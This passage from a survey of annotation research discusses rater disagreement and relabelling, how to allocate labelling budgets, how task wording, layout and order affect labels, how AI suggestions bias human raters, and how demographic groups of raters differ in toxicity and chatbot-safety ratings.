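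A rater may also change a label because they have learned to recognise something they missed before, and the new label may then be the better one. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that raters gave the same texts before and after their main labelling work.

### VariErr: asking raters to judge their own reasons

Relabelling shows that a rater changed their answer, but not why. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, also asked for reasons. They gave 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI to four raters, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. Raters could give an item more than one label but had to write a sentence explaining each. This produced 1,933 label-reason pairs.

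In the second round, the same raters saw all the pairs of labels and reasons for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, which gave 4 × 1,933 = 7,732 judgements. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report a gap of at least a month between the rounds, while Chew and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, report two months. Each rater spent about 15 hours on this round, or 28 seconds per judgement.

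In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The raters had given all three labels:

- One rater chose entailment, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four rejected this in the second round, including the rater who wrote it.
- Two chose neutral, because the premise mentions only how low the price might be. All four accepted both of their reasons.
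- One chose contradiction, because the premise says cents and not $5. This rater later rejected the reason, but two of the others accepted it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. Entailment and contradiction are therefore both errors here. Contradiction would not count as an error if the other raters' opinions decided the matter.

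Raters accepted 88.6% of their own pairs. Removing the pairs they rejected raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement came from labels that the raters themselves rejected. But items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.76, so much of the variation remained. Keeping only the pairs that most of the other raters accepted raised alpha to 0.69, though this is less informative because it removes unpopular labels by design.

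The paper also reports that raters identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. But only 129 labels meet the paper's definition of an error, so at most 129 items can contain one. The figure of 188 seems to count every item on which a rater rejected one of their own reasons. Neither number can be used to estimate how common errors are in ordinary data, because the items came from a collection chosen for its close votes.

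Not every rejected label is a careless error. Raters saw everyone's reasons before judging their own labels, so a better argument may have changed some raters' minds.

The second round still provided information that vote counts could not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, only 35 were errors according to the raters' own later verdicts. When they instead ranked the labels by how often the other three raters had accepted the reasons given for them, the bottom 100 included 47 errors. The comparison favours the four raters because they also defined what counted as an error, but the result is a reason not to treat rare labels as wrong.

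### The reanalysis by Chew and colleagues

Chew and colleagues tried out their measurement model, which separates the effects of items, raters and occasions, on the VariErr data. They judged the labels by two standards. Under the first, a label was wrong if it differed from the consensus, the label whose reasons had received the most acceptances. Under the second, a label was wrong if the rater who gave it later rejected their own reason for it.

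When consensus was the standard, items differed more than raters did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus (95% interval 7.3 to 11.2). The ratio of probabilities was smaller. In the model, a typical label had about a 6% chance of departing from the consensus on an unambiguous item and a 35% chance on an ambiguous one.

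This result follows partly from how they measured ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if two or more labels each had a reason that at least one rater accepted. If raters accept reasons only for neutral, the item is unambiguous, and a label can differ from the consensus only if nobody accepts the reason for it, not even the rater who wrote it. Once someone also accepts a reason for entailment, the item becomes ambiguous and a minority label can be defensible. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the measure comes from the same raters' judgements and only describes where disagreement occurs. Features of the text itself, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

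When each rater's later verdict was the standard, the pattern reversed, with more variation between raters (a standard deviation of 1.19) than between items (0.05). A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels. The model's estimate is about 2% for a rater one standard deviation below the middle and 21% for a rater one standard deviation above it.

This could mean that some raters labelled more carelessly, or that some judged their own work more strictly. A third analysis, of all the judgements in the second round, suggests that the raters differed in strictness. The judgements depended heavily on who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08) and very little on who had given the label (0.13).

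Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than one shared truth. Their own formula for individual truths requires the variance due to labellers and to particular pairs of labeller and judge to be far larger than the variance due to items. But they estimated the variance at 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was due to judges. A mixture of difficult items and strict judges would explain these figures at least as well.

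The data are also a weak test of whether raters are consistent from one occasion to the next, because the two "trials" in the consensus analysis were two ways of scoring the same label, not two rounds of labelling. One of the two scorings took into account the rater's later verdict on the reason.

This data set shows that withdrawn labels and lasting differences between raters can occur together, but four raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. Even if each rater's tendency were measured perfectly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 1.19 would run from about 0.7 to 4.4. The differences between items are better established because there were 500 items.

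### More items or more raters

A project that can pay for 1,000 labels could give 1,000 items to one rater each or 100 items to ten. Suppose it wants to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people find safe, and K raters each label all N items. The variance of the estimate is

I/N + R/K + E/(NK)

where I is the variance between items, R is the variance between raters' general leanings, and E is everything else. If raters have no general leanings and I and E are both 1, one rater on 1,000 items gives a variance of 0.002, while ten raters on 100 items give 0.011. More items are better. But if R is 0.1, the figures become 0.102 and 0.021, and ten raters are much better, because a single rater's strictness affects every item.

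Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a labelling budget when comparing two models. They simulated a panel of raters, a model whose answers followed the same distribution as the raters', and a worse model whose answers contained added noise. They then checked whether a significance test could detect that the first model was better. For every data set, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to detect this on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten raters per item. They note that the usual practice of using three to five raters comes from research on training models, not on testing them.

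The best way to divide labels between items and raters depends on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items when scoring models against the majority label, and adding raters when measuring how well models match the full range of opinion. With one rater per item, each label's observed share is either 0% or 100%, so a 70–30 split in opinion can't be detected.

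*Forest vs Tree* treated every label as independent, although most raters label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real labels and keeping track of who gave them. In a toxicity data set where each rater had labelled a batch of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

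The best number of raters per item also varied widely. For a worse model with 30% of its answers changed at random, the best number for measuring accuracy was one on the toxicity data, 40 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and 100 on a set of texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries. The advice to add items when measuring accuracy is therefore only a rough guide. With 20% of answers changed, even 50,000 labels were not enough to compare accuracy on the chatbot conversations. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of item rather than at random, so a project would do better to run a pilot on its own data than to copy these numbers.

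## Experiments that change the question put to raters

Relabelling shows how stable the answers to a question are, but not how raters would have answered a different question. To find that out, researchers write several versions of a task with the same items and assign raters to versions at random.

Random assignment matters because raters differ. Suppose one project asks whether "Well done, genius" is toxic, another asks whether it breaks a civility rule, and the first gets more yes answers. The difference could come from the questions or from the people each project hired. Random assignment gives each question a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the question. If individual raters' rates of answering yes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gap between two questions has a standard error of 4.7 points with 20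 raters per question and 1.5 points with 200.

### Reporting features or judging violations

If a rule bans certain features, it seems to make no difference whether raters look for the features or say whether an item breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules. Any one of three features was enough to break each rule:

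- **Clothing:** a dress code against high skin exposure, printed text or images, and short shorts or skirts.
- **Meals:** a school policy against high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- **Pets:** an apartment building's rule against dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- **Comments:** a forum's rule against negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

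Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, chosen because at least one feature was arguably present. For each item, 20 Mechanical Turk raters who did not know the rule said whether they saw each feature. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers then converted the first group's answers into verdicts by counting any rater who had reported a banned feature as having found a violation.

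Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings. The average share of raters finding a violation rose by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothing and pets in between. The result for comments could be due to chance, because a test at the 5% level can flag that many items even when there is no real difference. The test also misses real differences, since 10 votes out of 20 is not significantly different from 14 out of 20. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the feature group dissented.

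The doctrinal paradox cannot explain the gap, because the researchers worked out a verdict for each rater before averaging and never took a majority vote on the features. Mistakes might explain part of it. A rater with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting each of three absent features has a 14% chance of reporting a violation, while a rater who gives only a verdict can make only one mistake. But raters who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. They may have been matching their answers to the verdict they had just given, although in a smaller check, giving the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference to the verdicts.

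Raters who knew the rule also knew more about the setting, and the same outfit may seem to show a lot of skin at an office but not at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group the feature questions with some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's verdicts still differed on average from those of raters judging the rule. For meals and pets, the context had no significant effect on the feature group's verdicts. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. The context given was vaguer than the rules, so context may still matter, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

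The researchers did not assign raters to conditions strictly at random. They released each condition in successive batches and barred people who had done one from doing another in the same setting. Raters recruited on different days may differ, and judging the rule paid slightly more because it took longer. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some raters. It also went in the same direction in four separately recruited settings, which is unlikely to have happened by accident.

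The difference carried over to trained models. For each setting, the team trained one model on verdicts derived from features and another on direct verdicts, then scored both against direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on features were less accurate and reported more violations where there were none. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from making 20% to 40% of the training labels noisy, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The scoring favoured the models trained on direct verdicts, because raters had been asked the same question for their training labels as for the test labels. The result therefore shows that verdicts derived from features are a poor substitute for direct verdicts, but it does not show that direct verdicts are more accurate.

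Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt. A mistaken verdict could harm someone, while a mistake about a feature only misdescribes the world. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as aggressive. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rater should say yes. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, the rater should say yes only when the chance is above two-thirds, so a rater with the same 60% estimate will find no violation. Zewe's MIT News article *Study* quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

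The team treats the direct verdict as the one to reproduce, because such systems are meant to automate human judgement. A landlord who wants to keep out every large dog might prefer the feature labels, since the rule doesn't provide for the benefit of the doubt.

### Inviting opinions or prescribing a standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide in advance whose standard its labels will express. Descriptive guidelines invite raters to apply their own views, which makes the data set a kind of opinion survey. Prescriptive guidelines set out one standard and ask raters to apply it whether or not they agree with it. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about features.)

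Descriptive guidelines suit a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful, or a developer who wants to estimate how many users would accept a model's decisions. They require many raters from a clearly defined population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters but covered only 15 posts. Prescriptive guidelines suit a company that has to apply its content policy consistently. Someone has to choose the standard, possibly overriding minority views, and write guidelines detailed enough to cover most cases.

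The choice also determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the project should fix the problem. Under descriptive guidelines, the raters may hold different views. Röttger and colleagues warn that a project that chooses neither approach gets labels that neither represent a range of views nor consistently reflect one.

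To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every rater labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
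| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria instead of feelings raised agreement only when raters had detailed guidelines. Raters with only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views. The kappa paradox does not explain the difference, because the figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups, between 67% and 71%. But the experiment shows only that people can follow detailed guidelines. Guidelines with a different definition of hate speech might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

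### Screens and sequences

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 raters to one of five layouts of a task that involved labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per question in each layout.

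| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensiveness | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensiveness and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensiveness for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensiveness for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

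Raters who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before labelling any for offensiveness found a quarter more hate speech than raters who answered both questions on one screen. Raters also labelled fewer tweets offensive when they answered that question second for the whole batch, perhaps because they were tired by then. Some of the other differences are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the second and third layouts is significant, but it would be only about two standard errors even if all the labels were independent. They were not, because each rater gave so many. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, asking about hate speech first raised the share labelled as hate speech from 39.3% to 46.6%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

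The layout had less effect on models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the yes labels and on the no labels, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensiveness and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from the others.

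The experiment shows that layout affects the labels, but not which layout gives the right ones. Kern and colleagues point out that if each tweet has a true label, layout effects are errors. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, the choice of layout changes what the data set measures. They suspect that most projects put all the questions on one screen because this takes fewer clicks, which should make labels cheaper but is no reason to expect them to be better.

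Raters also react to the items they have just seen. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three data sets that the preceding item affected the next label, sometimes making it more like the preceding item's label and sometimes less. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that raters' judgements depended on the order of the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater, who scored how subjective texts were, noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

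If every rater saw a mild insult straight after a death threat, they might all find the insult harmless. Showing each rater the items in a different random order stops this effect from always falling on the same items, though it does not remove the effect.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Projects often try to make a difficult judgement more reliable by dividing it into smaller ones. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, asked six physicians to rate 300 answers that doctors or language models had written to patients' questions. Three physicians rated each answer. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, switching between the two methods during the study.

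Rating single sentences raised agreement on whether the information was correct from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.90. Agreement was still 0.88 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was. They used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick every option equally often. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can therefore be high simply because nearly everything is correct.

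Rating single sentences instead of whole answers lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a claim about a drug's dose on its own, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks was poor with either method, partly because no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. Rating sentences also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239.

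Asking raters to score separate criteria can reveal disagreements that don't show in an overall mark, since two raters can agree that an answer deserves a good mark but disagree about why. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters gave fairly reliable overall marks to students' written answers, but reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics.

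*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) uses separate criteria to find the source of disagreements. The task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offered a buyer, such as lower costs or better safety. Experts had trouble choosing one category per sentence, so the team replaced the choice with nine yes-or-no questions, three for each kind of benefit. Most of the instability came from a few questions, which the team could then reword. But nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, so even with clearer wording, a rater who had to pick one would often have left out another reasonable answer.

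Asking raters to compare items can help when they agree on the order but not on the scale. If one expert scores two paintings 4 and 3 and another scores them 2 and 1, their scores differ but they prefer the same painting. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts agreed more when they compared pairs of images than when they scored images one at a time. Agreement rose most for vague qualities such as overall merit and least for colour. However, comparisons cannot show whether the better image is good enough.

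In tests with language models as raters, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria could make the models agree more with each other without bringing their ratings closer to those of human experts.

### Showing raters a machine's answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested with 410 raters how a model's suggestions change the labels people give. In the main part, raters chose from 20 themes for each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4.

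A majority of raters chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the interface displayed them. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Raters felt more confident but did not work faster, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

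These labels made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses labels people gave or adds labels they did not. Its average score was 0.47 against the labels people gave alone, and 0.79 against those they gave after seeing its suggestions. The suggestions could also change a research finding. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

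Some of these changes may be improvements, since a rater can easily overlook a theme in a list of 20, and a suggestion could remind them of one that fits. The experiment can't separate such reminders from uncritical acceptance of the suggestions, because it had no independent standard for the right themes.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using a task with definite answers. Its 2,784 raters checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The interface attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and added deliberate errors. They randomly varied whether raters who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate raters could earn a bonus.

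Having to supply the right figure, rather than only say that a figure was wrong, made raters miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other raters, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, but mentions only the missed errors.

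Raters who were more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the raters had taken the survey. The kind of error mattered more, as raters caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Every rater saw a suggested figure, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without one.

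When judgements are numerical, researchers can measure how far a suggestion moves each rater. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, records an estimate before and after the participant sees a machine's prediction and calculates

|final − own| / (|final − machine| + |final − own|)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50%, the result is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A result of 0 means the pathologist ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula does not account for direction, so moving away from the prediction, from 40% to 30%, also gives a positive result of 0.25. The study therefore also tests whether estimates shift towards the prediction on average.

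Whether a suggestion helps can also depend on the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect classifier, four weeks apart and in random order. With the classifier, students recorded their own answer before seeing its advice, and changed that answer in only about 10% of cases. Answering first may have made them harder to sway than Schroeder and colleagues' raters, although the two tasks were very different.

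With the classifier's help, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels published with the X-rays. Developers had trained the classifier on labels from the same source. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the 50 images, and this panel graded 23 of them as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the doubtful images, where the classifier's advice had moved students towards the published labels. The gain was also not significant when all the doubtful images were counted as healthy, or all as arthritic.

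The panel's grades are not clearly a better answer key. Before discussing the images, its members agreed with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale, and they tended to give grades higher than the published labels. When the same student answers were scored against each key, only the published labels gave clear evidence that the classifier had helped.

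## Comparisons between groups of raters

To find out how much disagreement depends on who the raters are, researchers recruit raters from different groups, give them the same items and compare the labels. They can't randomly assign a rater's age, race or beliefs, as they can a question or a screen layout. Most of these studies concern offensive or unsafe language, where a rater's background seems most likely to matter. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as natural language inference.

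### Beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. The raters then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes.

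Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. For the prejudiced posts, ratings of offensiveness correlated at −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs and at 0.45 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. In a sample that was 13% Black and 85% white, that gap accounts for about 1% of the variance in raters' average scores, while the scale of racist beliefs accounts for 26%.

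The second figure may partly mean that people are not offended by views they share. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and some of the posts express the same opinions. In one, the writer asks why there is no white history month.

The links were weaker for the other posts. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09). Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, although the team had expected a difference. For posts with swearing, the strongest correlation was with traditional values, at 0.25.

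In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Raters with more racist beliefs again found the prejudiced posts less offensive, and conservatives found the posts in African American English more offensive. Projects seldom collect the information needed to check for such patterns. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech data sets, found that more than half of them (78) report nothing about who the raters were, and only three report raters' political leanings.

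### Conversations rated by a mixed panel

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the larger part, 173 raters from India and the United States labelled 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each conversation. In the smaller part, 123 Americans each labelled all 350 conversations. The team dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a yes to any of them counted as a rating of "unsafe".

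Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts together. They begin with a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the white raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black raters. A gap this large would arise by chance in about 2% of conversations, so a few of the 350 might have one even if race made no difference. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here, but a single chosen example can't show how common such gaps are.

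Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations did. The estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for white men. South Asian women were more likely than white raters of either gender to choose an answer other than "safe".

The overall importance of these characteristics is harder to estimate. A statistical model that gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline explained 58.8% of the variance in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%, but the rise was bound to be small because a rater's baseline already includes whatever their background contributes. Without the baselines, the added variables explained 28.1%. That is too high an estimate for demographics alone, because it includes the phase of data collection, which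 was associated with the largest differences. The phases had mostly different raters, and the last one also had different conversations.

Researchers can also test whether people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else. *GRASP* (2023) calculates both kinds of agreement for DICES and for a second data set, D3. In D3, women's agreement was 0.110 with each other and 0.108 with other raters, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. Raters aged 30 to 50 agreed less with each other (0.089) than with raters of other ages (0.104), so they hardly form a group with a shared view.

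### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

Suppose one group of raters marks 60% of comments as offensive and an equally large group marks 50%. Overall, 55% of the labels are "offensive", so the variance of a label is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1% of the total. Someone who always guesses "offensive" is right 55% of the time, and knowing each rater's group would not improve that accuracy.

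The same gap can still change a data set, because majority voting magnifies it. If every comment split the groups in these proportions, a panel of 25 people from the first group would label a comment offensive 85% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel from the second. The make-up of a panel can therefore matter a great deal even when group membership barely helps to predict each member's judgement.

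In social science, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much group membership helps a model predict individual labels in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation, and a third used groups of the same sizes with randomly assigned members. The version with real groups predicted labels no better than the one with random groups. For women's labels, the F1 scores out of 100 were 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

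Group information may have added nothing because the basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested models on raters whose labels were not in the training data. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five data sets, including the smaller part of DICES, with 2,614 raters in total. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

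For familiar raters, these details did help, but mostly when nobody else shared the same combination. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits. An ID number worked much better for this. Results from other studies are mixed. An earlier one led by Fleisig found that demographic details improved predictions but ID numbers did not. DICES also had only 104 raters, too few for a model to learn how each combination of four characteristics affects labels.

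Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked directly for differences between groups of raters in four data sets of harmful language. Two of these were a set of offensive Reddit comments with 262 raters and a set of hate speech with 1,385. In both, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own once the analysis included a baseline for each rater. An earlier analysis of the Reddit comments had found group differences, but it did not include these baselines.

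Leaving out the baselines can make chance variation look like a group difference. Suppose two groups of 20 raters each label 50 comments, and about half the labels are "offensive". If all 1,000 labels per group were independent, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. But if individual raters' rates of saying "offensive" have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 5.2 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they could have missed modest differences. They still found some effects that depended on both the rater and the text. In the Reddit data, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores.

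Raters with similar backgrounds can also differ more from each other than groups differ from one another. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected labels for sexism on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Each dialect had three raters, who labelled all of its comments and had to be citizens of the country, born and still living there.

| Dialect | Sexist by majority label | Lowest and highest rate among the three raters | Comments with a split vote |
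|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 42.7% | 36.7% to 49.2% | 37.8% |
| Egyptian | 34.5% | 32.4% to 36.2% | 29.5% |
| Moroccan | 49.2% | 33.2% to 55.3% | 34.8% |

The three Moroccan raters differed by 22 points on the same comments, while the majority labels for the three dialects differed by at most 15. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because all nine raters got at least 95% of the hidden test questions right and, on 96 repeated comments, gave the same answer as before 93% of the time on average. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the raters had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

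The study cannot show whether Moroccans see more sexism than Egyptians do. The Moroccan comments came from different videos and may have been more sexist, and three people are too few to represent a country. Comparing the countries would take many more raters and some comments that all of them could understand. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead clusters raters by how often their labels agree.

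### The rater far from the average

If most raters miss something, the few who notice it will be far from the average. Fleisig and colleagues therefore object to treating such raters as biased or inept. Suppose a comment contains a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but that 13% of raters recognise as a taunt. Half of randomly chosen panels of five will include nobody who recognises it, and only 2% will have a majority who do. On the rest, the one or two raters who recognise the taunt are outvoted and look careless.

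Quality checks may remove raters who often disagree with others. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement as one sign of unreliability, though they inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding anyone. Answers far from the average are not a sign of knowledge either, because random clicking also produces them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether each rater's answers are consistent with one another, which can expose random clicking without penalising raters who hold unusual but steady views.

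Fleisig and colleagues also argue for giving more say to the people a model's decisions affect more. This argument is based on fairness rather than knowledge, so it would hold even if those people read the comments exactly as everyone else does. Fleisig and colleagues want projects to choose openly between "democratic" labelling, which counts everyone equally, and "expert-driven" labelling, or something in between. They count lived experience as a form of expertise.

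One objection is that belonging to a group does not make someone an expert on it, because members disagree with each other and some may never have encountered the taunt they are rating. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, argues that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders misses the variety of views inside a community. Similarly, Sap and colleagues found that a rater's race was a poor guide to what that person would find offensive.

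Belonging to a group only makes relevant experience more likely, so a project should look for the experience itself. For example, it could ask raters what a phrase means before asking whether it is offensive. Group membership also matters more for some items than for others. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which members of certain groups, such as LGBTQ people, tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic. A test on general comments would dilute such an effect.

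In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether recruiting raters by background is enough to change the labels. They created 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that looked harmless but that someone with direct experience might read differently. They recruited 104 raters, half of them for such experience, for example because they had migrated. These raters found the posts more relevant to their lives than the other raters did (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but the two groups' ratings of harm did not differ significantly.

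Before they began, some raters in each half talked to a chatbot about their experiences, and they could reread a summary of the conversation while they worked. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for raters who did not have the conversation. The difference was larger among people who had not been recruited for their experience. The conversation may have reminded raters of something relevant or hinted at what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers doubt the second explanation because agreement was lower among raters who had the conversation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.066 compared with 0.111. But a hint that sways some raters more than others would also lower agreement.

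### Lay raters and specialists

Training and professional experience are easier to verify than lived experience, but there is little evidence about how they affect labels for harmful language. The best comparison comes from the smaller part of DICES, in which specialists, staff who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety tests, also labelled all 350 conversations. One specialist labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label.

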